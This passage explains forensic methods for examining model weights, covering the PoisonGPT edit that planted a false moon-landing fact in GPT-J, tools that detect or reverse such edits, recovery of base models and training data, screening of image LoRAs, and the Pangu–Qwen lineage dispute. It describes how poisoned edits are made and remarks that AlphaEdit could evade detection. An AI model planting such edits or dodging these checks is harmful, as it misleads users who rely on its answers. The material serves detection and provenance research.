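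Inferring which optimiser was used does not identify the person who chose it. To test whether weights can identify people, researchers would need many models from each of many developers, all trained with the same dataset, architecture and framework. The stylometry experiments used a similar control by comparing contestants who had all solved the same problems. Without such controls, a classifier that seemed to identify a developer might only be detecting their employer's data.

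## PoisonGPT: a false fact planted in a copied model

A modified model's weights can be excellent evidence of what somebody changed if the investigator has something to compare them with, though they are poor evidence of who changed it. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, is a useful test case because its creators published what they had done. With a copy of the original model, an investigator could have located the edit by subtracting the original weights from the modified ones. The edit is harder to find without that copy, but researchers have since developed methods that can sometimes reconstruct parts of the missing evidence.

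### The demonstration

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, a language model with about six billion weights made by the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, a company about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from. They used a published editing method to make the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" of the real group's name. In their imagined scenario, a school builds a history chatbot on the model and its students learn the wrong answer.

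The edit took very little work. Huynh and Hardouin gave the editing program the start of a sentence, a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and a new ending ("Yuri Gagarin"), and the program calculated the change to the weights. It also returned a copy of the weights it had overwritten. If the person making the edit saves that copy, an investigator who searches their computer may find the missing original weights.

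To show that ordinary testing would miss the edit, they ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements. Accuracy differed by only 0.1%, so a platform that screened uploads with ToxiGen would have treated the two models alike. The result is much weaker evidence for their claim that the altered model stayed accurate on every other prompt, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history.

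Hugging Face disabled the repository after more than 40 downloads, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). A spokesperson told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the platform's rules. Huynh and Hardouin write that the platform acted because they had publicly admitted the model was malicious, so the case doesn't show whether Hugging Face would have found the edit without that admission.

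### Account, permission and purpose

If Mithril had kept quiet and somebody had noticed the wrong answer, the account name would have pointed misleadingly towards EleutherAI. The missing letter would have suggested an impostor, though, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the group's real name. As in the JFrog case, linking the account to its owner would have required the platform's records.

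Mithril was probably entitled to edit GPT-J, but not to publish the result in the way it did. EleutherAI released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and republish it but requires a notice in the files they change. Hugging Face lets account holders upload models, but not deceptive ones. Huynh told Vice that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned that it would upload this model.

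Mithril's Hugging Face page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but it did not mention the false fact. Mithril's later blog post called the exercise purely educational, but also invited readers to join the waiting list for its certification tool. Vice called the exercise both a promotional stunt and a proof of concept. It was probably both, but examining the model's weights would not have revealed either purpose.

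### The trace of a rank-one edit

The editing method was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, explain how it works. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a small network that processes the representation of each word or word fragment. Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs in the middle layers are essential for retrieving facts. ROME therefore changes a single matrix of weights in one of them:

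W′ = W + uvᵀ

W is the original matrix, W′ is the edited one, and u and v are two lists of numbers. The product uvᵀ is a matrix in which every row is a multiple of v, and u contains the multipliers. Such a matrix has rank one.

Here is an invented example with nine weights, where u = (1, 2, −1) and v = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3):

| Row | Known-good version, W | Suspect model, W′ | Difference, W′ − W |
|---|---|---|---|
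| 1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.6 | −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 |

All nine weights have changed, but the suspect matrix doesn't look odd by itself. The pattern appears only in the last column, where the second row is twice the first and the third is the first with its signs reversed.

The same arithmetic explains why a benchmark can miss the edit. When a list of numbers k enters this part of the layer, the model multiplies it by the matrix, and the edit adds (k·u)v to the result. For k = (1, 1, 3), k·u is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so the original and edited matrices give the same output, (0.6, −0.4, 2.1). For k = (0, 1, 0), k·u is 2, and the edit adds (0.4, −0.2, 0.6). ROME chooses u so that the edit changes the output for the subject of the fact but barely changes it for most other inputs, and chooses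 v to steer the model towards the new answer.

An investigator could find PoisonGPT's edited layer by downloading EleutherAI's official copy of GPT-J and subtracting each of its matrices from the corresponding matrix in the suspect model. If ROME made the only change, only one MLP matrix would differ. That matrix has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 67 million weights, but the vectors u and v that define ROME's edit contain only about 20,000 numbers between them.

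Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for confirming the pattern. It splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. For a pure ROME edit, the difference has only one piece. If somebody saved the suspect model at a lower numerical precision, rounding would create tiny differences in every matrix, and the investigator would look for the one matrix whose difference has a single piece much larger than the rest.

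Other kinds of modification leave different patterns. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND are other methods for editing facts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix.

| Modification | Matrices that differ | Rank of each difference |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | One | One |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND | Five or six in the experiments by Youssef and colleagues | Low, if the edit covers few facts |
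| LoRA fine-tuning | Often dozens or hundreds | No higher than a limit the developer sets, such as 8 or 32 |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Usually high |

A rank-one difference doesn't prove that somebody used ROME, because LoRA with its rank set to one, applied to a single matrix, would produce the same kind of difference. An editor who expected this comparison could also lightly fine-tune the whole model afterwards, so that every matrix differed. The planted edit might still stand out as an unusually large part of the difference, but that would depend on how much the fine-tuning changed.

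The subtraction also doesn't directly reveal the false fact, but an investigator who has u could run a large collection of questions through the model and see which ones trigger the edit. The motive would still be unknown. Youssef and colleagues give the example of an edit that updates the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. If made with ROME, this correction would have the same mathematical form as the Gagarin edit.

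### Without the original matrix

The original model behind PoisonGPT was public, but the hospital's investigator may have no earlier version of the surgery classifier. Youssef and colleagues studied this situation for language models. They assumed that the investigator has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix or any information about the planted fact. Their main experiments used GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

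An investigator can detect a ROME edit by measuring how similar the rows of a weight matrix are to one another. ROME edits a matrix by adding an update, uvᵀ. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows point the same way, so adding it makes the matrix's rows more alike. For one type of fact, this raised the average similarity in GPT-J more than 25-fold. The edited matrix then stands out from those in the model's other layers, so the investigator doesn't need an earlier copy of the model. PoisonGPT was also a ROME edit of GPT-J, so the test should work well on it. The test doesn't work on Llama 3, where about half the update's rows point in each direction and their effects on similarity largely cancel out.

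Another test uses SVD to split the suspect matrix into pieces. A ROME edit tends to dominate the largest pieces, so removing them should disturb an edited model more than an untouched one. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the largest pieces and had the model continue 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The untouched GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and the edited versions gave 2.46. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, at 1.36 against 1.84. These averages suggest that the test has some value, but an investigator can't tell from them how often it would wrongly flag an untouched model.

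To find out what somebody planted, the researchers built a tool called EditScope. They produced many edited versions of the same matrix, each with a known false answer, and inserted them into the model one at a time, always using the same five meaningless tokens as input. They then trained another part of the model to output the planted answer based on the edited matrix. After training on 600 matrices, EditScope correctly identified the planted answer for 97.6% of new ROME edits to GPT-J, and for 94.4% when the facts were of a type it had not seen in training. For Qwen2.5, the hardest of the four models, the figures were 91.2% and 87.5%.

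Such a tool would ideally output "Yuri Gagarin" when applied to PoisonGPT, without being asked about the moon. The investigator would still have to work out which question the name answers. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as someone's profession or country of citizenship. It was right for 96% of GPT-J edits when choosing between two types. With 30 types, its accuracy fell to 57%, compared with about 4% for a baseline.

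EditScope has a practical problem that its accuracy figures don't reflect. The obvious way to make its 600 training matrices is to edit the original model 600 times. But an investigator who had the original would not need EditScope, because subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's would be quicker and more certain. An investigator might be able to edit the suspect model instead, but every training matrix would then also contain the unknown edit, and Youssef and colleagues didn't test this approach.

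Their method for reversing an edit needs no training and replaces the suspect matrix with a version that lacks the k largest pieces. The researchers tried this on 310 ROME edits and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it had produced before the edit. For GPT-J, removing one piece restored the original token in 32% of cases, removing two did so in 73%, and removing 14 gave the best result, 80%. With 14 pieces removed, only about 2% of the edits still worked. The best results for the other models were 95% for GPT2-XL, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5.

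An investigator without the original outputs can't tell which k is best, but for GPT-J the choice hardly matters, since every value from 3 to 15 gave between 76% and 80%. More seriously, the method removes false answers more reliably than it restores the original ones. In one example, the researchers had changed Llama 3's answer about Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the reversal, the model answered the United States, which an investigator could mistake for the original answer.

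*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) objects that the largest pieces of a matrix may also hold legitimate knowledge, and proposes shrinking only selected entries within each piece. Youssef and colleagues had found that reversed Llama 3 models did about as well as edited ones on six general language tests. This is reassuring about the models' broad abilities, but PoisonGPT showed how easily such tests can miss a single changed fact.

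The choice of editing method matters most. AlphaEdit is designed to avoid disturbing a model's other knowledge, and its edits are much less prominent in the matrix. EditScope identified the planted answer for only 1.9% of AlphaEdit changes to GPT2-XL and 2.8% of those to Llama 3. The researchers could still reverse edits, but on Llama 3 they had to remove 2,162 pieces to restore 64% of the original outputs. Someone repeating PoisonGPT could use AlphaEdit to avoid these tools.

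### Recovering the original from its other descendants

An investigator who needs a missing base model for comparison may be able to reconstruct it from other models that people made from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, by Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), introduces Spectral DeTuning, a method that reconstructs a base model from several LoRA fine-tunes. They present it as an attack, because it could undo safety training when a company has published only the safer versions of a model.

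The method relies on the fact that each descendant consists of the same base matrix plus its own low-rank change. For n descendants W′₁ to W′ₙ, it looks for one shared matrix W and n separate changes Mᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where the rank of each Mᵢ is at most r

The calculation starts by averaging the descendants to get a rough estimate of W. It subtracts this estimate from each descendant and uses SVD to keep only the r largest components of each difference, which are its first estimates of the changes. It then subtracts the estimated changes from the descendants, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats the process until the estimates converge. It doesn't need training data or need to run the model.

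Five descendants were enough to recover Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Horwitz and colleagues compared images from the recovered model and the true original, using a measure of visual difference on which zero means identical. The recovered model scored 0.009, while the fine-tuned models averaged 0.514. For Mistral-7B, a language model, they used 12 descendants from ordinary fine-tuning and eight from a later stage of training on human preferences.

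All the descendants must come from the same base model, which an investigator can check by subtracting one descendant's weights from another's. If they share a base, the base cancels out and leaves a low-rank difference. When the researchers added a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group based on version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank, so they could identify and remove it. The same subtraction also let them estimate r.

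The method doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which Horwitz and colleagues expect to be the hardest case. It also recovers only the common ancestor, which may be older than the last version anyone authorised. The hospital could use the method only if the classifier's supplier had made LoRA versions for several customers. If the hospital had trained the classifier for itself, those other versions wouldn't exist.

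If the original GPT-J had disappeared, an investigator examining PoisonGPT might not have needed to reconstruct it. LoRA's inventors at first applied the method only to the attention matrices, which are separate from the MLP, and some developers still do this. A model fine-tuned from GPT-J in this way would contain the original MLP matrices unchanged. The investigator could subtract the corresponding matrix from the suspect one and see the rank-one pattern again.

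Related models can also help to expose a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compared a suspect fine-tune with clean fine-tunes, scored every token in the vocabulary by how much the differences singled it out, and standardised the scores against the ordinary variation between six pairs of clean fine-tunes. With scores from the MLP weights, the top-ranked token came from the trigger in every test on four small models, the largest with 494 million parameters. Standardised scores from the attention weights failed completely on two of the three models with reported results. Without standardisation, even the MLP scores failed completely on two of the four small models. The unstandardised MLP scores also failed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where a trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th. The researchers did not test standardised scores at that size.

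### Approximating the missing training data

If somebody fine-tuned a model instead of editing one fact, the investigator will want to know what data they used. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the data from the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which requires access to the base model.

Training on a text moves each weight slightly up or down. The researchers' method, SELECT, calculates how each text in a large public collection would move the base model's weights, then picks a set of texts whose combined effect would move the old weights towards the new ones. When the model is a classifier, the suspect model supplies the labels for these texts.

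In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four topics. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, none of which were in the original data. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the original data. The method did less well on film reviews, where the three figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

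So SELECT can find data that has a similar effect in training to the original data without recovering the original itself. The news passages it selected shared 85% of their vocabulary with the real training data, compared with 82% for randomly chosen passages. In the experiments on Llama models, the selected texts were much better for training than random ones but no closer to the real data by either of the researchers' measures of similarity.

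This limits what an investigator could conclude about poisoned data. Suppose somebody had retrained the surgery classifier on records with false labels. If a method like SELECT found similar records elsewhere, the tampered classifier would label them, so the mistakes in the reconstructed dataset would come from the classifier. The investigator could not tell from them what labels the attacker had used, or whether any of those labels were false.

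The method is more promising when the investigator already has a candidate dataset, perhaps from a technician's laptop. Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the pool, where it made up from about 10% to about 90% of the texts. As the share rose, the selected texts became more like the original data, and the models trained on them became more accurate. The researchers suggest that someone might locate the real data this way, but they didn't report how many of the original texts SELECT picked out.

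Sometimes it would be enough to know the proportions of different kinds of training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates these proportions from the weights of BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. In a test on GPT-2, its estimates were more accurate than those of simpler baselines, whether fine-tuning had stopped early, at the usual point or long after. For the hospital, such an estimate might show that a retraining had relied heavily on data from one group of patients.

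### Checking an image model without producing images

The simplest way to find out what somebody trained an image generator on is to request pictures and look at them. Investigators who suspect that the training data included child sexual abuse material need a method that doesn't produce pictures, because even attempting to generate such images is illegal in the United States and elsewhere.

CameraForensics, a company in Bristol, set this problem for mathematicians in ESGI's *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*. It asked for ways to infer which kinds of images had dominated a fine-tuned model's training data, and it restricted the experiments to harmless subjects such as food and vehicles. It also distinguished a model's capability from its intent, because many models can produce illegal images when prompted in certain ways, although nobody trained them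 for that purpose. An investigator can learn much more about someone's purpose from evidence that they fine-tuned a model on such images than from evidence that the model can produce them.

Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in a report with the same title, propose combining four kinds of evidence: the model's internal representations of concepts, the path it takes as it turns noise into an image, changes in its parameters, and an encoding of the network. They call the framework promising and recommend controlled experiments to test it. It therefore has no known error rate, and an investigator could not yet rely on it in court.

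Other groups have tested narrower methods. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) screen the small LoRA files that people share to specialise an image generator. They load the file into its base model, feed in random noise, and run the model's usual image-generation steps, recording the network's internal activity without converting the result into an image. They average this activity over many random inputs to get a profile of the file, then use a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag profiles that look harmful.

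The researchers first tested this on files they had made themselves, 1,000 trained on ordinary images and 1,000 on legal adult pornography. They varied the training settings so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a particular setting. On some image generators, a simpler classifier that worked directly on the weights did better, but the researchers found that it was partly recognising which dataset a file came from, not whether the content was explicit. An investigator has to watch for the same error, because a classifier that relies on recognising familiar datasets may fail on a file from an unknown source.

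*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) infers the subject of the training images more directly, from the largest SVD components of the LoRA file, without running the model. The researchers used only legal substitutes, the closest of which was the age of the people in harmless pictures. Their results suggest that the subject can be identified from the file, but they don't establish how well the method would detect illegal material.

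### Tests on models made by other people

Youssef et al. and Morris et al. tested their methods only on models they had edited or fine-tuned themselves, because they had to know the right answers to measure accuracy. But nobody in these experiments was trying to hide a change, and the researchers knew what kind of change to look for.

Horwitz and colleagues took their fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion from CivitAI, a public site where people share image models, so other people had chosen the training data and settings. The original model was also public, which let the researchers check the recovered weights against it.

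*What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes a way to check whether a fine-tuned image generator has learned a particular concept. The method compares the generator's inner workings with those of its base model and needs no images. The researchers tested it on 771 models from online communities and 320 of their own, and reported more than 90% accuracy. The investigator has to name the concept in advance, so the method suits a specific suspicion better than an open search.

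Suriyakumar and colleagues' work comes closest to a real investigation. They tested their screening method on files from CivitAI and, through organisations legally authorised to hold them, on files that offenders had trained on abuse images. They report that it reliably detected both explicit and illegal specialisation. Their definition covers only files trained directly on such images, so it leaves out harmful models made by merging others.

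## Pangu and Qwen: a dispute over which model another was made from

An investigator can find PoisonGPT's edit by subtraction because the model it came from is known. On Hugging Face, however, naming a base model is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models there document no parentage. Developers also sometimes deny a parent that others think they have found, as Huawei did in July 2025 when an anonymous group accused it of building one of its Pangu models from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The dispute was about the model's lineage, meaning the chain of models it descends from, and the public evidence has not settled it.

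### The accusation

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six names with no affiliation except the "Honest AGI Community". In an article for the news site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

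Pangu has 72 billion weights and Qwen has 14 billion, so Pangu can't be an unmodified copy of Qwen. Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many smaller networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen, which means turning a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, typically by copying its MLPs to make the experts, and then continuing to train it. The attention matrices, which govern how a model combines information from different tokens, can carry over unchanged.

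The evidence came from those attention matrices. Each layer has four of them, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This gave four curves for each model, with one point per layer. The query curve, for example, is

S^Q = [σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L]

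where L is the number of layers. They rescaled every curve to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculated the correlation between the corresponding curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means that the curves have the same shape, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If one model had more layers, they stretched the shorter curve to match.

Because of the rescaling, doubling all the weights in a matrix type would not hide a copied model from this test. But the test doesn't compare individual weights, so two models could have perfectly matching curves without a single weight in common.

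The correlations between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. In a wider comparison of 12 models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with a known parent. One that NVIDIA had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B had virtually the same curves as Llama. Qwen1.5-MoE was a closer parallel to Pangu. Its developers had made it by upcycling a dense model, and its curves still strongly resembled that model's.

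HonestAGI also pointed out that the MLP matrices of Pangu and Qwen had similar curves despite the models' different architectures, and that Huawei's published code contained a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue reported. The strongest argument against Huawei is that upcycling alone would explain all of this.

The paper also speculated, beyond its evidence, that Huawei wanted to show off its Ascend chips while under pressure from export restrictions, and that the model's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". Comparing weights cannot show what Huawei's engineers knew.

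### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had made key innovations in the architecture and that Pangu was the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, it also said it had trained the model from scratch and that its open-source components were properly licensed and marked.

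This is a good explanation of the copyright notice. Developers routinely reuse the code that defines a model's layers, and open-source licences generally require them to keep the original notices. A copied program file doesn't show where the weights came from, because a developer can run someone else's code on randomly initialised weights. The notice shows only that Huawei's team used Qwen code, which Huawei didn't deny.

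Huawei could also point out that Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, so it splits text into different pieces. HonestAGI had to account for this difference, and Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had started with random values for the pieces that didn't match. This is possible, but they offered no evidence that Huawei had done it.

The statements reported in the press responded to the charge but gave outsiders nothing to check, such as early saved versions of the model or training logs. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. That seems too strong. The formula is simple and Huawei had released the model, so anybody with both sets of weights could have repeated the calculation. But repeating it would only have confirmed the figure of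 0.927, and the disagreement is about what that figure means.

### How unusual a correlation of 0.927 is

Two language models may resemble each other even if neither was made from the other. Developers use much the same architecture and training methods, and the first layers of a model often differ from the last ones in a characteristic way. If two unrelated models both have weights that spread out more towards the last layer, their curves will correlate. Daily temperatures in Paris and Berlin correlate strongly over a year for a similar reason, since both cities have summers and winters.

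An ordinary significance test doesn't deal with this. It estimates how likely two curves with no relationship would be to match so well by chance, and it treats every layer as separate evidence, although neighbouring layers tend to be alike. An investigator needs to know how well the curves of independently trained models match, which requires measuring many such pairs.

Yoon and colleagues had a comparison group, but 12 of the 14 models they list belong to the Qwen or Llama families. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports the same statistic for 27 pairs of models from different developers. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five of those scored higher than the 0.927 reported for Pangu and Qwen. The highest score was 0.956, for Llama 2 7B and a DeepSeek model.

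If five in every 27 unrelated pairs score this high, a score of 0.927 multiplies the odds that Pangu came from Qwen by at most 5.4 (27 divided by 5). That would justify a closer look but is far from proof. The rate is also uncertain, because the 27 pairs involve only eight models.

Chen and colleagues also calculated two other measures. Their own, Trace, replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the squared weights and covers the MLP matrices as well as the attention matrices. The other is *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), which pairs up the layers of two models and compares their attention weights more directly.

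| Pair | Relationship | HonestAGI's statistic | Trace | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B | Disputed | 0.927 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | Unrelated | 0.956 | 0.360 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 0.952 | 0.622 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B | Unrelated | 0.492 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | Same developer, dense and mixture-of-experts | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.667 |
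| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | One made from the other | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The first two columns of scores are hard to reconcile. The average weight in a matrix is usually close to zero, which makes Trace differ from the standard deviation only by a constant factor, and that doesn't affect a correlation. The two measures should therefore agree closely on the attention matrices. For Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the MLP matrices would need an average correlation of about −0.44 to bring the overall score down from 0.956 to 0.360. That seems unlikely, so someone should check how Chen and colleagues calculated the 0.956 before using it against HonestAGI. If the Trace figures are the better guide, 0.927 would be much more unusual than it looks in the first column.

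Trace is also an unreliable basis for an accusation, because adding a tiny amount of random noise to the weights reduced its score for two Gemma models from 0.617 to 0.029.

AWM looks more promising for this dispute. In Chen and colleagues' results, none of the 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.01, while Mistral's dense and mixture-of-experts models scored 0.667. Zeng et al. report that AWM correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated pairs in their own tests, which covered six kinds of later change to a model. An investigator would learn more from running AWM on Pangu and Qwen than from further debate about the 0.927 figure, although the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported for Pangu might have weakened the trace of any parent model.

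Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage tool can make. Their tool, modelDNA, prints each score next to scores for unrelated pairs of models. It withholds a verdict when the estimated probability of a relationship is between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.9, it describes the weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. HonestAGI could have described its correlations in the same terms, which would have given Huawei much less to deny.

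### Testing a model by its answers

All these comparisons need both models' weights. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders have black-box access and must work from the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test designed for this situation, which includes the comparison with unrelated models.

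The investigator draws many short random prompts. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because almost any model would complete them the same way. The investigator sends every prompt to the suspect model and the possible parent, and records only the first token of each answer. The similarity of the two models, μ, is the share of prompts on which these tokens match.

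The investigator then measures how often the suspect agrees with each control model. The controls are similar to the possible parent in purpose and ability but are definitely not ancestors of the suspect. A test of a French coding model should use other French or coding models as controls, since otherwise an ordinary resemblance between two specialised models would look like descent.

The investigator then checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. For each control, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal.

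Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and the closest of nine controls on 55%. The p-value for this difference is about 0.012. With 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Each additional comparison is another opportunity for a lucky result, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

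α / (m − k + 1)

where α is 0.05. With nine controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, the next below 0.05/8, and the largest below 0.05. The investigator reports a parent only if all nine pass. In the example, the closest control has the largest p-value, so 0.012 is low enough as long as the other eight pass too.

Often there is no single suspected parent. The investigator then measures the suspect model's similarity to every candidate and control, picks the most similar one, and tests whether it beats all the others. If the most similar model is a control, the investigator names no parent.

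Nikolić and colleagues tested this on popular models from Hugging Face. One benchmark had ten possible parents and 100 derived models, mostly with one to four billion weights. The other had 57 possible parents and 383 derived models, all with fewer than a billion. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models (its recall).

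On the second benchmark, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even small differences in similarity become statistically significant, and they can have causes other than descent, such as similar training data. The correction does not rule out these causes, because it only guards against chance results.

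The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. HonestAGI's comparison group had the same weakness, because most of its models came from two families.

The test also relies on nobody trying to defeat it. A developer who knew about it could alter the model's answers to random-looking prompts. And if the true parent isn't on the list, the test may identify a close relative of the parent instead, much as closed-list stylometry attributes code to the wrong programmer when the real author isn't listed.

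### Searching 600 candidates

How much a match is worth depends on how many models the investigator tried. Imagine 600 candidates, exactly one of which is the suspect's parent, and a test that detects a true parent 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for 1% of the others. An investigator who tests the candidates one by one should expect 0.9 true matches and 599 × 0.01, or about six, false ones. The probability that any given match is correct is then

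0.9 / (0.9 + 5.99) ≈ 13%

So a test that is wrong about only one unrelated model in 100 would still produce mostly false accusations. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each comparison:

| False alarms per unrelated candidate | Expected false matches | Expected true matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% |
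| 0.0083% (5% divided by 599) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95% |

The table keeps detection at 90%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold would also miss more true parents. Nikolić and colleagues avoid much of the problem by first choosing the most similar model and then running a single set of tests on it. When they named one possible parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

Twelve models form 66 pairs, and one of those pairs has to have the most surprising correlation. The 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen is therefore stronger evidence if HonestAGI already suspected the two models, perhaps because of the copyright notice, than if it searched all the pairs for a striking one. The paper doesn't make clear whether the suspicion or the comparison came first.

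### Comparing wrong answers

Identical wrong answers from two pupils are much stronger evidence of copying than identical correct ones, because good pupils give the same correct answers without copying. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The method's name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars infer which text was copied from which by comparing inherited variants.

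Comparing free-form answers is difficult because a model can express the same meaning in many ways, and fine-tuning or a new system prompt may change the wording. Stemma therefore uses multiple-choice questions. When each question has four options, a model's choices sort the questions into four groups. Zhang and colleagues call these groups induced decision regions and expect a model to inherit many of its parent's regions, including the mistaken ones.

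Preparing the test requires access to the possible parent's next-token scores, which is easy for an open model like Qwen. The investigator asks the parent each question several times with the options in a different order, and keeps questions that meet these conditions:

- The parent picks the same option in nearly every order, so it isn't just favouring the letter A.
- It prefers that option by a wide margin, so a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change the answer.
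- The option is wrong.
- An unrelated model rarely picks the same one.

The suspect model then answers the selected questions, again with the options in every order. The score is the share of its answers that match the parent's, and an answer that doesn't clearly choose an option counts as a mismatch. The investigator needs only the text of the suspect's replies.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of this selection with Qwen 2.5 7B. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of the model gave the same answer as the original 32 times, and a separately trained Qwen3 model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10. Random guessing among four options would also give 10 matches on average, so the selection had removed almost all the agreement between the two unrelated models.

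The main experiment covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models whose developers had altered the weights through methods such as fine-tuning and merging. The reported AUC was 0.967, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. With the threshold set to allow false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. A second experiment kept the weights and varied how the models were deployed, for example by changing the prompt. On 1,260 pairs from 91 deployments, the AUC was 0.995 and the detection rate 93.5%. Stemma was therefore less accurate when the weights had changed than when the prompt had, which makes sense because a new prompt leaves the inherited weights unchanged.

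These rates are close to those in the example with 600 candidates. An investigator who gave one named parent a 50% chance before the test could be about 99% sure after a match, while one who had tried 600 models one by one would be only 13% sure after the same result. Both figures assume that the 1% false-alarm rate also holds for the models in dispute. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested against a provider who tries to detect the questions and answer them differently.

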